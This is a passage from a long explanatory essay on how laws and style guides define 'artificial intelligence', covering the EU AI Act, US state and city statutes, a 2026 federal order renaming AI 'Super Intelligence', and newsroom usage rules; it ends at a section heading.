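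Judges in Bulgaria have already asked the Court of Justice about the boundary. In one case, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation fell under Article 86(1) of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. The Sofia court asked 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Another case concerns software that simulates a road accident from data an expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The judges asked whether the software is a "high-risk AI system" when a court relies on the expert's report.

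Multiplying a tariff by minutes of calls looks like a clear case of applying rules that people wrote. The accident software is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how its simulation works. The Court may not reach the tariff question. Smith (2026) argued in May, in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, that the telecoms case could not yet succeed under Article 86 and had other structural problems.

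### Duties that follow the use

A broad definition causes fewer problems in the AI Act than it would in many laws, because being an AI system creates very few legal obligations by itself. The Act bans a few practices outright. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which are safety components of regulated products, some of those products themselves, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 50 adds transparency rules. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements.

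An ordinary spam filter is an AI system with no special duties. A chatbot that suggests recipes has to meet the transparency rules, but if a company sells the same model as a tool for ranking job applicants, that tool is high-risk. Its provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, log what the system does and design it so that people can oversee it. Some systems on the list of high-risk uses are exempt, for instance those that only perform a narrow procedural task.

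This arrangement resolves most of industry's complaint, since a sales spreadsheet would have had nothing to comply with, but not the complaint about BOSCO. The list of uses matters only once someone has shown that the software is an AI system, so a rule-based program that decides who gets a benefit can be exempt from duties that would apply to a machine-learning program making the same decision.

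Being classed as an AI system created no legal duties by itself, with one exception. Article 4 required everyone who provided an AI system, or used one professionally, to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, whether the system was a spam filter or a hiring tool.

### General-purpose AI models

Attaching duties to uses works badly for a model that has no particular use. The 2021 proposal relied on a system's "intended purpose", but an LLM can write a poem, summarise a contract or grade an exam. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter for such models. The Council's 2022 text used the term "general purpose AI systems", the Parliament's 2023 text used "foundation models", and the final Act uses "general-purpose AI models".

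Article 3 defines general-purpose AI models as those that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into other products. A spellchecker clearly does not qualify, and neither does a network trained only to translate. But a translation app that runs on an LLM contains a general-purpose model, so two apps that look identical to their users can differ in law.

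The Commission has since offered a rough measure, which presumes that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ calculations and can generate text, speech, images or video, unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a hundred times as many, are presumed to carry "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

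The category is narrower than "AI" and fits its purpose much better, but its boundary is also hard to draw. The Act distinguishes a model from the product built around it, as GPT-5 differs from ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues propose counting the trained weights and their arrangement as the model, and everything else, including the interface, as part of the system. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model". The distinction can determine who is held responsible. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, the court held the app's developers, not the maker of the underlying model, responsible for obscene material because parts of the app had elicited it.

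### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final regulation, dated 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July and did not change Article 3(1). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the regulation added definitions of smaller companies to Article 3 and lengthened the definition of "safety component", but kept the definition of a general-purpose AI model and the main duties of its providers.

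Under the new definition of "safety component", an AI system that only makes a machine more efficient or convenient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. Lawmakers explain in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that the old definition was too unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They narrowed this term, which comes later in the Act, without reopening the argument about what AI is.

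They also softened Article 4. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee any particular level. This removes much of the burden for systems that meet the definition but fall under none of the Act's other rules. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office now generally supervises that system instead of the national authorities.

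The largest change was to the timetable. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. One reason is that the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels has only gained time. The delay also postpones any test of the definition, because a bank with a logistic-regression credit score has little reason to argue about the word "infers" until the duties apply to it.

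## Laws that name narrower things than AI

Many laws outside the EU avoid the question of what AI is by regulating something narrower. Some cover models based on the computing power used to train them. Others cover software that generates text or pictures, or software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. These terms remove some of the uncertainty around the word "infers" in the EU's definition of AI, but they also give companies new ways to fall outside the law.

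### Frontier models

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train a "frontier model". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" basic calculations. A computer doing a billion calculations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The EU defines a general-purpose AI model similarly.

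New York's RAISE Act uses California's definitions almost word for word, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. The original bill's definition also required computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but an amendment that the governor signed in March 2026 followed California instead. Both states put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A frontier developer with less revenue mainly has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models.

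Both statutes still rely on the broad term. They define an "artificial intelligence model" as a system that can infer how to generate outputs, which is the OECD's wording for an AI *system*. Sun and colleagues criticize this kind of confusion. It does little harm here because the doubtful cases, such as a credit-scoring formula or a word-list spellchecker, use far fewer than 10^26 calculations.

The threshold will become outdated, though. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a dangerous ability that took 10^26 calculations in 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2028, and a model that had it could be far below the threshold. As companies buy more chips, fairly ordinary models will also cross the threshold and count as "frontier". A developer can't stay under it by training in stages, because the count includes later fine-tuning. But neither statute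 mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, so a company that copies someone else's model this way may stay well below the threshold.

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, though it can only recommend changes. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but the legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The final terms are narrow partly because they are precise and partly because opponents asked for the law to cover fewer companies.

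### Generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, define it as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that uses such a model only internally is exempt. A California law on training data has a slightly narrower definition, in which the content must emulate "the structure and characteristics" of the system's training data. The law requires developers to publish documentation about that data for systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, according to a bill summary on CalMatters.

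The reference to training data excludes rule-based programs such as ELIZA and the 1954 translator. Neural translators and neural grammar checkers still seem to be included, as they were under the screenwriters' contract. That is reasonable for California's purpose, since a translator's training texts raise the same copyright questions as a chatbot's.

The Chinese measures fit machine translation less well. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A chatbot's developer can train it to avoid certain subjects, but a translation system that softens a dissident's article has mistranslated it. A term narrower than "AI" can therefore still be too broad for a particular duty.

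### Automated decisions

Colorado has tried to regulate the same problem with and without the word "AI". Its 2024 act covered any "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision" (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The state never enforced the act. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

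The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. A company that uses such technology has duties when the output materially influences a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or public benefits. It must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against them, it must explain what the software did, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision.

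Spain's electricity-discount program BOSCO probably isn't an AI system under EU law, but it would fit Colorado's definition because that definition doesn't depend on whether software learned anything.

The wording is narrow in purpose but covers a lot of software, so the legislators excluded 14 kinds by name, including calculators, databases, spam filtering and spell-checking. The 2024 act had a similar list, but Armstrong Teasdale's *Colorado Passes Legislation to Regulate Use of AI in Consequential Decision Making* explains that software on it lost its exemption if it played a substantial role in a consequential decision. The new list has no such condition for most items. An employer who used a spellchecker to reject every applicant whose letter contained more than three spelling mistakes could now claim the spell-checking exemption, although a court might well decide that rejecting people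 is a different activity. Chatbots are exempt only if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the California regulations cover only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business acts on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, weigh it with any other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision.

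If software ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 files, Colorado's act covers all 500 decisions, because the ranking affected them all. California's rules arguably cover only the 480 applicants whose files nobody read. A company could try to avoid California's rules by having the recruiter look at every file, but whether that worked would depend on how seriously she reviewed them.

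### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers computational processes "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgement. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition. Those that use such a tool must have it independently audited for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

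The city's rules narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace". The law applies if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer who gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and experience 30% each, therefore needs an audit. If the weights were 32%, 34% and 34%, the employer would not need one, though most applicants would rank about the same.

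For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The study does not conclude from this that most of the employers were breaking the law. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

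Later reviews had similar trouble. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, in a city with a very large number of employers. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. The city had particular difficulty with employers who neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

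Weak enforcement explains part of this, and a better definition wouldn't have fixed it. But the wording made enforcement harder, because whether the law applies depends on facts inside the company, such as how much weight it gives a score. The city could have required employers to state in writing either that they use no such tool or why theirs is exempt.

The Colorado attorney general's October 2026 draft rules include a presumption of material influence, which would make it harder for a company simply to declare itself exempt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that the presumption should be narrower. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

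### One chatbot under several laws

The statutes sort software by different features, so one product can fall under many of them. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants by text and scores them can fall under the Illinois Human Rights Act, among other laws. Since January 2026, that act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in hiring decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

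| Legal term | Where | Does it cover the hiring chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | California, New York State | Yes, if the model behind it took more than 10^26 calculations to train; the duties fall on that model's developer |
| Generative AI | California (training-data law) | Yes, if the system is publicly available; the developer must publish information about its data |
| Automated decision-making technology | Colorado | Yes, if the score affects who gets the job |
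| Automated decision-making technology | California | Only where no qualified person is properly involved |
| Automated employment decision tool | New York City | Only if the score stands alone, outweighs the other criteria or overrules them |
| Artificial intelligence | Illinois | Yes |
| High-risk AI system | European Union | Yes, with duties from December 2027 |

Some overlap between laws is harmless. A delivery van has to meet emissions rules, traffic rules and employment rules about its driver, and this causes no confusion about the word "van". But Colorado and California use the same term for different things, so a recruiter's routine can satisfy one state's rules and break the other's.

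### The case for specific terms

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (October 2025), Kara Williams of EPIC and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America make the case for narrow terms. They list technologies that people call AI, from ChatGPT and résumé scanners to spam filters and Google Maps, and suggest "automated systems" as the umbrella term instead. They argue that the word "AI" makes "every bill seem like a referendum on technological progress". A legislator who proposes a modest rule about one product then has to respond to accusations of delaying a cure for cancer.

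One proposal is for each law to name a type of technology, a setting or a harm. Its examples are criminalising intimate deepfakes made without consent, requiring developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, and banning chatbots from acting as therapists.

Writing laws about narrower things than AI is good advice, but Williams and Winters also note that none of that year's "AI bills" regulated everything under the label. Legislators were mostly writing narrow laws already, and the broad label did its harm in the debate about them. The categories Williams and Winters use also overlap. They put agents that set personalised prices under generative AI and algorithms that do the same under automated decisions, although a shopper would have the same complaint about both.

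### The ten-year moratorium

The breadth of "AI" mattered more in a federal proposal to stop states from regulating it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems".

The clause defined an automated decision system in nearly the same words as New York City's hiring law, including "statistical modeling" and "data analytics". Those words extended the city's protections to people scored by a simple formula, but in the House bill they extended the ban to state laws about such formulas. A state rule on how landlords use tenant scores, for instance, could have become unenforceable even if the score came from a spreadsheet-style calculation that nobody would call AI. Because the clause exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable software,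 the laws most at risk were the specific ones that Williams and Winters recommend, along with New York City's law and Colorado's 2024 act.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the clause, which they said put laws on deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls at risk. Seventeen Republican governors objected too. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she hadn't known the clause was in it. Senators tried a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety, but the exceptions didn't protect laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Many senators cared mainly about states' rights or children, so the vote was only partly a judgement on the definitions.

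President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states have continued to legislate. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Colorado replaced its AI act in May. The company xAI had sued over Colorado's original act, and its case could still delay the new one, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. In late November 2026 companies were still preparing for the California and Colorado rules to take effect on 1 January.

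### Legislating without the word

Some legal scholars think lawmakers should stop trying to define AI. In *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argued that a legal definition should cover what the law is meant to cover and nothing else, and that people should be able to understand it and apply it with confidence. He concluded that no existing definition of AI met these requirements. He proposed that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and name its main causes, such as a technique (reinforcement learning), an application (facial recognition) or a capability (acting on the physical world). Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley made a related argument in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), recommending that laws regulate behaviour whether a person or a machine is responsible for it.

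An article in Business Law Today proposes something similar for legislators, with eight categories based on what the software does, including generating content, making decisions about people, identifying them and moving machinery. Its reason is that politicians care what a system does to their constituents and shouldn't need to know how engineers built it. The article acknowledges that some categories overlap, and the hiring chatbot would belong in at least two.

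Replacing "AI" with narrower terms moves some of the difficulty of defining it to those terms. Legislators have to decide, for example, whether "facial recognition" includes a phone that checks its owner's face, and Colorado's needed the 14 exclusions once they had dropped "artificial intelligence". Still, it's easier to argue about whether a score influenced a loan decision than about whether software "infers", and people refused a loan by a fixed formula get the same rights as people refused by a neural network.

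A harder problem is that a law organised by risks covers only the risks its authors thought of. EU lawmakers found that a general-purpose model has no single application to name, and its developers sometimes discover what it can do only after training it. California's legislators wanted early warning of dangers they couldn't list in detail, so they needed a term, even a crude one, for the models themselves. Schuett's approach can accommodate this because it lets lawmakers name capabilities, but somebody has to measure a capability before a law can depend on it. Computing power is a poor substitute for that measurement, but a developer can calculate it before the model exists.

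## The 2026 order to call AI "Super Intelligence"

Colorado replaced "artificial intelligence" in its law with a term for software that helps people make decisions. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The new name sounds grander but covers the same software.

Trump had disliked the name "artificial intelligence" for more than a year. When his administration launched its AI plan in July 2025, he complained that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). That December he suggested "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, about "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme Intelligence". He posted several such polls, and "superior intelligence"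 won at least one, according to Walker's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026).

On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". He announced that US documents would say "super" from then on, and said he hoped other countries' documents would too. He then ran another poll, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super" over "superior". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order that followed cites no other consultation.

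The campaign for a new name may be linked to public distrust of AI. Walker reports that it came amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and that advisers had warned Trump that this distrust could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections.

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It requires agencies to use the new terms in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge" the old ones in those settings. Statutes keep their wording, and so do existing regulations, contracts and grants unless someone amends them. The order gives Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition.

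### What the new name covers

For now, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, the collected federal statutes. That section comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which copied the OECD's 2019 definition. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives" and so influences "real or virtual environments". Under its second sentence, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, such systems perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

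Suppose a government department has a spam filter that works by counting words. People gave it the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. It perceives its environment by reading incoming messages. Its model is a table of word counts, which it uses to estimate how likely a message is to be junk. If that probability is high enough, it decides to move the message, which changes a virtual environment, the inbox. The filter meets every part of the definition, so under the order it is called "Super Intelligence".

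Chatbots fit the American definition less clearly than spam filters do, because an LLM's objectives aren't clearly "human-defined", a phrase that the EU's legislators dropped. The American definition also leaves "content" out of its list of outputs. A court would probably still include LLMs, since they predict the next word.

Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the order changes the government's terminology but not the scope of federal law. However, the new term probably suggests greater ability than the old one. Langer and colleagues found that "artificial intelligence" already suggests more ability than "algorithm", though they didn't test "Super Intelligence".

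This matters when the government buys software. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). A contractor could meet that description with a program that learned to count people in a corridor. A company could also advertise an ordinary spam filter as Super Intelligence and cite the president's order as justification.

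### The case for changing the name

Trump's complaint about "artificial" has some merit, because the word has two meanings. It can describe something real that people made, as in artificial light, or an imitation, as in artificial flowers. Anyone who takes "artificial intelligence" in the second sense will expect an imitation, and may underestimate a system that does the work as well as a person. The White House made a similar point in its fact sheet, saying the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking.

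The order mainly argues that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term came into use. This is a fair description of the machines. When John McCarthy chose the term in 1955, the Georgetown translator, which used six rules, was less than two years old. The order is also right that today's systems do more than automate a single skill.

But McCarthy and his colleagues named a very ambitious goal, and getting closer to it is a strange reason to stop using the name. "Artificial intelligence" doesn't imply any particular level of ability, just as "aircraft" didn't, and people kept that word when jets arrived.

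Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, defended the new term by saying it reflects where the industry is heading, from specialised programs towards versatile ones (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also defended it. Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Trump said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times.

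The bigger weakness is that these reasons concern the most capable systems, while the order renames everything in the statutory definition. People can reasonably argue about whether frontier models deserve the new name, but nothing about those models is a reason to rename a spam filter. Companies also use one kind of AI to justify another when they cite the benefits of solar mapping to defend data centres for chatbots.

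### The word already had a meaning

In research, "superintelligence" means an intellect well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. It is usually written as one word, while Trump's term is two capitalized words, but they sound the same. Walker couldn't establish whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept. The Federal Trade Commission confused the two terms in a press release after the order, writing "superintelligence".

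On 23 September, the day after the UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence. They mean AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

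Under the president's definition, a ban on Super Intelligence would outlaw the department's spam filter and the National Hurricane Center's forecasting models. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill describes what it bans, so a judge is unlikely to be confused, but a voter who hears about it for ten seconds on the radio might be.

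The new name changes the meaning of other statements too. On 13 November a communications failure stopped flights across the United States, and a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether AI might be involved. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," he replied, then said he couldn't rule anything out.

| Statement | With the order's meaning | With the researchers' meaning |
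|---|---|---|
| "We will only encourage super intelligence" (Trump at the UN) | The government will support AI of every kind | The government will support building machines that outthink everyone |
| Congress should ban superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Congress should ban all AI, including spam filters | Congress should ban one kind of future system |
| Nobody can rule out SI as the cause of the flight stoppage (Mullin) | Some software may have failed | A machine cleverer than any human may have grounded the planes |

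Trump's statement could be true in both senses, since he also told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. The other two statements are reasonable in one sense and absurd in the other.

The shared name also makes it easy to equivocate. Someone could argue that the government has used Super Intelligence for years without a catastrophe, so fears about superintelligence must be exaggerated. This resembles the equivocation about seventy years of AI and chatbots, but it is harder to catch because the two terms sound identical.

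Campaigners can make their meaning clear by saying "artificial superintelligence", as ABC News did in its headline *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). That phrase depends on "artificial", the word Trump wanted to remove.

Representative Ted Lieu of California wants to keep the term "super intelligence" for its older use. He wrote on 1 December that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI", except when referring to a frontier LLM at or close to "the high bar of super intelligence". This is the better way to use the two terms, though someone would still have to decide which models are close enough to that bar.

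### Who has switched

The next day, 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". His office's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), calls this "declaring the obvious".

The two orders leave companies with two terms, SI and AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, warns that the terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all. A firm that sells a résumé-ranking tool to a federal agency and to California might describe it as SI on one form and AI on the other. Both labels are correct today, but if Congress later defines SI more narrowly, the SI label could become wrong even though the tool hasn't changed.

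Federal officials have mostly complied, Giella reports, but many pages mix the terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, a supply chain agreement, describes it as the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, an acronym that would no longer fit the name under the new policy. The Pentagon announced an initiative using the old terms the day after the order, and the National Institutes of Health put up banners warning visitors that they may see both terms.

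Much of the mixture of old and new terms follows from the order. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order sets no date for agencies to switch, so an agency whose page still says "AI" has broken no rule. The order also leaves older documents and legal wording unchanged. DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026) reports that a State Department cable extends the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but exempts legal language and historical records. Congress also wrote some names into law, including the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which appears in the same chapter of the US Code as the definition of AI, on the government's publishing site, govinfo.

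New bodies are also given the new name. In September Trump called for an "AI Force". By October it was called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Because "intelligence" in Washington also means information gathered by spies, a newcomer could easily mistake the force for an espionage unit.

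Outside government, "Super Intelligence" has become a sign of allegiance. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, his rocket company's AI unit, SpaceXSI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. Trump attacked the *Wall Street Journal* in October for continuing to use "AI" and has called people who still use it "the enemy". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on 29 November that he intended to make the new term compulsory across the country (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026), though the order itself binds only the executive branch. "AI" was at least politically neutral, but a company that now has to choose between the terms may consider the president's reaction more than which term suits its product.

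Kratsios's proposal was due on 28 November, and no draft was public by early December. He may have met the deadline, since he only has to send the proposal to the president. Wiley Rein expects it to affect laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research. If Kratsios keeps the definition as broad as it is now, the statutory term "Super Intelligence" will cover spam filters. If he limits it to frontier models, the name will fit better, but agencies will have no official word for everything else, because the order bars them from acknowledging "AI".

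Either version would need Congress, where members still use "AI" in their bills. In the first week of December, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which covers the most advanced models. It is one of the strongest AI bills so far, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

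## Newsroom style guides and proposals to stop saying "AI"

The president's order on "Super Intelligence" applies to federal agencies, but most people pick up words for new technology from the news. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, tries to make reporters use "AI" more carefully through its *Associated Press Stylebook*, a usage guide that many American newsrooms follow. Some scholars and campaigners want writers to stop using the term altogether.

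### What the AP asks for

The AP first published guidance on AI in August 2023. Meir's announcement listed ten key terms, including "training data" and "generative artificial intelligence". Bauder (2023) reported that the AP expected to revise the guidance every three months because the subject was changing so fast.

*AI - Artificial Intelligence*, a guide on a Hofstra University site, reproduces the AP entries as they stood before the 2026 edition. Under these entries, writers spell out "artificial intelligence" on first use and can use "AI" after that or in a headline. They don't call a chatbot "he" or "she", or attribute thoughts or feelings to it. They don't use "ChatGPT" for chatbots in general, or treat "machine learning" as a synonym for AI. They also distinguish AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build systems that match or outperform people at a wide variety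 of tasks. PR Newswire's *AP Style Rules to Remember in December and Early 2026* (2025) repeats the rule about headlines and adds that the AP doesn't use "gen AI".

The entries are not quite consistent. The AP defines AI as systems "trained on vast datasets", which excludes Deep Blue and every other program that runs on hand-written rules. But if all AI learns from data, it's hard to think of any AI that isn't machine learning, so there is little reason to warn against treating the two as synonyms.

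The rules also make the vaguest term, "AI", the easiest one for a reporter on deadline to use. Reporters can write "AI" without explaining it, but they have to explain "machine learning" to a general audience and spell out "large language model", because the AP reserves "LLM" for technical contexts. Each rule is sensible on its own, since many readers don't know these terms.

The AP's 58th edition, from May 2026, does better with the newer term "AI agent". According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, it tells writers who use the term to explain what the technology is doing in that particular case. It also has an entry on "AI slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI, and advises against using "vibe coding", slang for programming with AI tools, except in quotations.

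### Other newsrooms

Most newsroom guides set out what journalists may do with AI, so they also face the problem of what the word covers. *AI Is the Elephant in the Newsroom. How Are Journalists Reacting?* (Krichel, 2026) describes several Canadian guides. In 2023 the chief editor of CBC News, the public broadcaster's news service, wrote that AI had long been "baked into much of our daily work and tools", such as auto-complete and translation. The CBC therefore couldn't sensibly ban AI, and it names the uses it is concerned about. Its journalists need permission from the standards office before they use face recognition or voice matching in an investigation.

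PressProgress, a smaller outlet, doesn't use generative AI to create editorial content, and otherwise uses AI only as an assistive feature of another tool. The *Globe and Mail* warns that even using AI to remove typos from an interview can change what a source meant, which is a good reason not to assume that minor-sounding corrections are harmless.

The AP's rules for its own staff, revised in July 2026, are also organized by task. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for tasks including early research, translation, transcription, document summaries, headlines, grammar and spelling, but a journalist must review everything it produces. Very different programs can do these jobs, but the AP doesn't need to distinguish between them because it requires the same check for all of them.

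The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, uses specific terms instead of "AI" wherever it can. Its briefing *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026) still opens with the OECD's definition of AI, because it covers everything under the label. The briefing draws on three peer-reviewed papers that together covered 97 newsroom and press policies. These policies dealt more with generative AI than with analytic AI, meaning software that sorts or interprets existing material, and they rarely gave practical advice on tools bought from outside companies. A policy written with chatbots in mind can therefore fail to address a translation program that renders doctors as men and nurses as women.

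### How often journalists just say "AI"

In *"AI" discourse as misinformation*, an article for Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, Kaiser argues that American journalists usually write plain "AI" when they mean something narrower. His evidence is a monthly chart of references to AI, generative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI) in US national media from November 2020 to November 2023, drawn from the news database Media Cloud. He thinks decades of films have taught people to picture something like AGI, so an article that calls a chatbot only "AI" can mislead them even if every fact in it is right. He wants journalists to write "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" instead.

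The chart supports the claim about word choice better than the claim about misinformation, because readers who see "AI" in a headline and "ChatGPT" in the first sentence know which kind the story means. The data stop three months after the AP's first guidance and a year after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show whether reporters have become more exact since. Hayden Field, who covers AI for the technology site the Verge, was still wishing for "a better vocabulary" when Williams and Winters quoted her in October 2025.

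### A Pulitzer Prize for work with "AI"

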